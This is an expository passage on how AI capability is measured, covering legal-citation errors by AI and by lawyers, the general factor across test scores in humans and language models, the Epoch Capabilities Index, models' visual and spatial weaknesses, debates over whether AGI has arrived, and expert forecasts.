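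Many people in court also give the model less useful information than test writers do. Lawyers wrote the questions in the Vals and contracts studies, and they knew which facts mattered. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often leave out important facts or describe their claims in terms of popular misconceptions. The worst outcome, and probably the most likely, is that the model accepts the misconception and bases its answer on it. A good lawyer would ask questions first, which neither the lawyers nor the AI could do in Vals's research test.

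Some users are careless, and a warning doesn't always help. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a lawyer in Alabama promised a court that he wouldn't cite a made-up case again, then cited more made-up cases in the next sentence. Other lawyers say they had no time to check. These mistakes are poor evidence of what the best systems can do, because many of the lawyers used free or older models, and a model that can't search a legal database can't confirm that a case exists.

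Giving a model a database helps, but a person is still needed. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using search tools. It found 84.4 percent of them, but its F-measure was only 55 percent, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. It was worst at noticing wrong page references, partly because page numbers for many decisions are hard to get without a paid subscription.

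### Lawyers make mistakes too

Defenders of legal AI point out that lawyers misquoted cases long before ChatGPT. A commentary in Above the Law says that courts seldom mentioned such errors then and almost never punished them. No similar database exists for human mistakes, so Charlotin's makes AI look worse by comparison.

In *A Typology of Typos* (2026), Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park look for the effect of AI in millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. They report that roughly 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, with no spike after language models became popular. This is the best evidence that AI has not flooded the courts with bad citations, but it can't rule out a smaller increase. If AI wrote a tenth of all citations and invented 2 percent of those, it would add only 0.2 percentage points to the 6 percent, and Sobel and his co-authors say it is very hard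 to tell invented citations from human errors at this scale.

Many of the defective citations that make up the six percent still lead readers to the right case despite a mistyped number. The figure therefore also doesn't measure how often humans invent citations, so it isn't comparable to GPT-5.1's 6.57 percent.

Courts make more serious mistakes as well. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, inconsistencies meant that the court should have awarded less, and 32 percent contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. None of these errors involved fabrication. An imperfect tool could therefore reduce the total number of errors in overloaded courts, provided that someone checks its work.

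Sobel and his co-authors conclude that courts should not punish an error more harshly because AI produced it. A judge can still treat an invented case as worse than a mistyped page number, whether AI or the lawyer made it up, because it suggests that nobody read the authorities in the brief.

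## Scores across many tests, and what experts infer from them

Each contest between people and machines covers one kind of work. Researchers can also give many systems the same set of tests and check whether systems that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have studied people this way for more than a century.

### The general factor in people

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. This invented example has correlations of roughly that size:

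| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Shape puzzles | 0.56 | 0.49 | |
| Memory for digits | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Spearman proposed that every test partly measures one shared quantity, *g*, now known as the general factor. Suppose the strength of a test's dependence on *g* is 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and for shape puzzles, and 0.6 for memory for digits. Multiplying the strengths for two tests gives the correlation between them, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The four strengths are enough to reproduce all six correlations among the tests. Squaring a test's strength gives the share of the differences in people's scores that *g* accounts for, which is 64 percent for vocabulary and 36 percent for memory. The average over the four tests is about 50 percent, while in real studies of people it is usually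 40 to 50 percent.

The correlations don't show what causes them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the well-established statistical pattern from the theory that a single mental capacity produces it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same pattern appears if tests draw on overlapping selections from many separate abilities.

A general factor also describes how test-takers differ from each other, not how able they are. Psychologists find one at every level of ability, so finding one among language models wouldn't show that any of them is as capable as a person.

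### The general factor in language models

The pattern is stronger among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac collected public scores for 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, health and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the differences in the models' scores. Even arithmetic word problems and US history, which share almost no content, correlated at 0.67.

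Other studies have found a general factor, though they disagree about its strength. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed one across ten tests and 156 models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a single component explained 75 percent of the variation on eight Danish-language tests. Krakauer's figure was 90 percent, for 19 models on five tests. The original study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, instead divided the abilities of 29 models into comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these three were also correlated.

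The main objection is that models differ mostly in size and training, which could produce these correlations without any general ability. If students read different amounts of the same encyclopedia, those who read the most will do best at both chemistry and history. The two scores will then correlate strongly, even if nothing in the chemistry articles helps with history.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general score, so size explains about 29 percent of the differences in that score. Training data and methods may explain much of the rest. Developers had made many of the 591 models by adjusting or merging existing ones. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates by comparing the models' names, but this can't identify every pair with a common ancestor, so the sample contains fewer than 591 independent cases.

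Krakauer adds that developers build each model to improve on the last, train them on much the same text and tune them for well-known tests. Later models therefore do better than early ones at everything. Comparing models from the same period should reduce this effect. On four tests, the largest component's share of the variation fell from 92 percent for eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent for four models released from September 2024. Krakauer links the fall to models that specialise in reasoning, but four models are too few to establish that link. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

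The choice of tests matters too. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests involved spatial ability, and some were nearly interchangeable, such as health and ethics, whose scores correlated at 0.98. A single factor fitted the data poorly until they added a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

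Game engines show no such pattern. If three engines each play a different one of chess, Go and shogi perfectly and score zero at the other two, the scores for any two games correlate at −0.5, because the best player of one is useless at the other. Whatever causes the correlations among language models, a model's mathematics score helps predict its history score, while AlphaZero's chess rating doesn't help predict its performance at anything else.

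### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI merges scores from dozens of tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works much like the Elo formula, with a test in place of the opponent:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. If a test has a D of 150 and an s of 0.1, a model with a C of 130 should score about 12 percent, one with a C of 150 should score 50 percent, and one with a C of 174 should score 92 percent.

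Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the scores. If models that took two tests consistently did worse on one, Epoch gives that test a higher difficulty. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, The Epoch Brief, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. If that were still true, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would correspond to tasks about 28 times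 as long.

The index can't prove that ability is general, because the calculation gives every model a single value whether or not one value describes it well. Suppose one model scores 90 percent on every mathematics test and 10 percent on every law test, and another does the reverse. If the tests are otherwise alike, both models get the same middling value, which wrongly predicts that each will score about 50 percent on everything. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle's rating for language models across ten games has the same limitation, though the order of the models changed little when they combined the results in six other ways.

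Evidence for generality has to come from how well a single scale fits scores across many tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension dominates the scores on 39 tests. "Claudiness" is a pattern in the variation that this dimension leaves unexplained. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have long done better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall score predicts, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

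It would also be good evidence if the index predicted results on tests that Epoch didn't use to build it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured how well models can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text and supplied its ideas. The models' accuracy correlated with the index at 0.94. The encyclopedia objection applies here too, since newer models could be better at both for separate reasons. But the index is clearly of some use in predicting how a model will do on an unfamiliar test.

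It is less clear what the top scores on the index mean for ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Strong and weak spots

Models' test scores can show a strong general factor even when their abilities are very uneven compared with people's. If every model is bad at counting objects in pictures, but those that score higher on other tests are slightly less bad at it, counting scores will still correlate with the other scores.

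*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Across 19 types of question, the accuracy of people and of models correlated at −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' worst tasks. The negative correlation may not hold for questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong.

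The best models did at least as well as people overall on this exam. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent of the questions right on a single try, while individual people got 90.8 percent of the main questions. The human score is inflated because the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people solved.

Kelly and colleagues were more concerned with consistency. They wrote four versions of each question and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra managed this for 92.4 percent of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon for 80.5 percent. People were not given the same test. A person who was right 90.8 percent of the time and made mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right about 21 percent of the time. But people who understand an easy question would probably repeat the right answer more reliably than that.

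Spatial puzzles are a clearer case of models doing worse than people. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 125 puzzles, such as moving a sofa around a corner in a corridor, which they solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. People solved 94.1 percent, taking about half a minute per puzzle on average. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 16 models tested, solved 74.1 percent, despite a near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It did worst on puzzles that required following moving objects through a series of frames, solving 52 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for people.

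Most of the strongest models' failures came from misreading the screen. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar weakness in older models, in a task where players search boxes for hidden tokens. Only 11 people took part, and their main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened. Models could look back at the full record of their moves, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version when it was presented as pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text describing what the picture already showed. This large improvement suggests that GPT-5 could do the reasoning but had trouble seeing.

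Training can reduce such gaps. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 solved examples of their puzzles, and its success rate rose from 1.6 to 33.1 percent. It also improved on seven tests it hadn't trained on, including one that uses videos of real rooms. As with the models trained on poker, though, some of the gain may come from abilities it already had.

### How much one model can do

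Despite these weaknesses, a single trained model can now do a very wide range of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. In testing before release, the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on a cybersecurity test. The model can also operate a computer and browse the web.

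Research mathematics has changed fastest. AI systems earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, up from silver the year before. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Among the recent achievements of language models, Kelly and colleagues also mention a computer-checkable proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

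Like a chess win, a proof by itself is limited evidence of general intelligence, because a narrow system could achieve either through enormous amounts of practice, as AlphaProof did with proofs. A single model that can do both research mathematics and electronics design is stronger evidence. But companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements don't show how often the models fail.

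### Has AI already reached human level?

One way to answer is to list the main human abilities and test a machine on each. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of studies of human test scores. It has ten parts, each worth 10 percent:

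- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 just under 60. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they couldn't keep learning from experience after training.

Unlike a single index, this approach shows when an ability is missing, although the total score can still hide the gap. A machine with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would get 90 percent, but it would be like an employee who forgot each day's work overnight. It is also uncertain whether a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches the ten parts to human abilities but states that machine reasoning need not be identical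 to human reasoning. Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's avoid this problem because neither starts from a list of human abilities.

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that no person is good at everything, so a machine doesn't have to be either, and that it doesn't have to think as people do. People judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do across many subjects, and the four argued that the leading language models qualified by that standard.

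Their argument is strongest against anyone who demands perfection. It is weaker when it infers general intelligence from behaviour, because a model can have one ability without the others that nearly always accompany it in people. A bar exam score means less for a machine than for a person for the same reason.

More people accepted the conclusion as models improved. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had an interest in saying so, said AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), published in June, still treated human-level AGI as a future development.

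Some dissenters think no amount of computing would produce general intelligence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that language models can reason, translate and summarise, but defines AGI as the full replication of human intelligence in every part of human life. It argues that this requires a living, mortal creature to whom the world matters. No test score could settle whether that argument is right, just as none could settle Searle's objection to Deep Blue.

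The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI's achievements, however impressive, don't establish that it can invent new concepts and theories. People had posed the Navier–Stokes problem and developed the theory around it. The source of the method is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A major new theory from an AI would answer Klainerman's objection. But few well-educated adults have invented a mathematical theory either, so the objection is much stronger against the claim that AI equals the best human minds than against the claim that it has reached an ordinary human level.

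Hong's result is the most direct evidence against the claim that AI has reached the ordinary level of general intelligence. The leading models can solve problems that no Epoch employee could, yet they fell short of the standard for Epoch's own work. The two sides agree on most of these facts and disagree mainly about whether general intelligence requires an adequate level of every important ability or allows great strengths to make up for serious gaps.

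### What experts predicted

Forecasts are a different kind of evidence, because they record what informed people expected before they knew the result. For games, experts predicted some computer victories too early and others too late. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that it would take ten more years, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

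In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy made a bolder forecast from the games themselves. He reasoned that since computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should surpass them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians thought this was a joke because it rested on two data points, but says the estimate now looks conservative. Still, one good guess doesn't make the method reliable, and the two dates gave no reason to choose theorems rather than, say, driving or surgery.

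The surveys in this table show what larger groups of researchers expected. In the last three, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a lower standard, doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Survey | People answering | Even chance by | AI results since the previous survey |
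|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040–2050 | – |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | AlphaGo |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | AlphaZero, AlphaStar, Pluribus, GPT-3 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |

Game wins seem to have had little effect on these expectations. The 2016 survey took place a few months after AlphaGo's match with Lee, yet its forecast date was later than the one from before the match. That comparison is weak because the two surveys asked different questions of different people. The 2016 and 2022 surveys make a better comparison. Programs won at poker, StarCraft and several board games in those six years, and the forecast hardly moved. It then moved 13 years closer over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

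In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as those players had played. The median answer was more than 15 years. The researchers had just watched AlphaGo win, but they evidently didn't think it had learned Go as efficiently as people do.

The same researchers greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. They thought it would take more than 30 years for AI to have an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. Ten years later, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

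Small changes of wording also greatly change the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines could do every *job*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. These dates are therefore poor guides to when general AI will arrive. Changes over time in the answers to the same question are more informative, because they show which results surprised researchers.

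Newer forecasts rely more on measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI models choose which experiments to run, and estimates that this ability has doubled every three months since December 2025. Substituting that estimate into an existing forecasting model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The researchers call this substitution naive because it assumes the trend will continue and that their easily checked tasks resemble real research.
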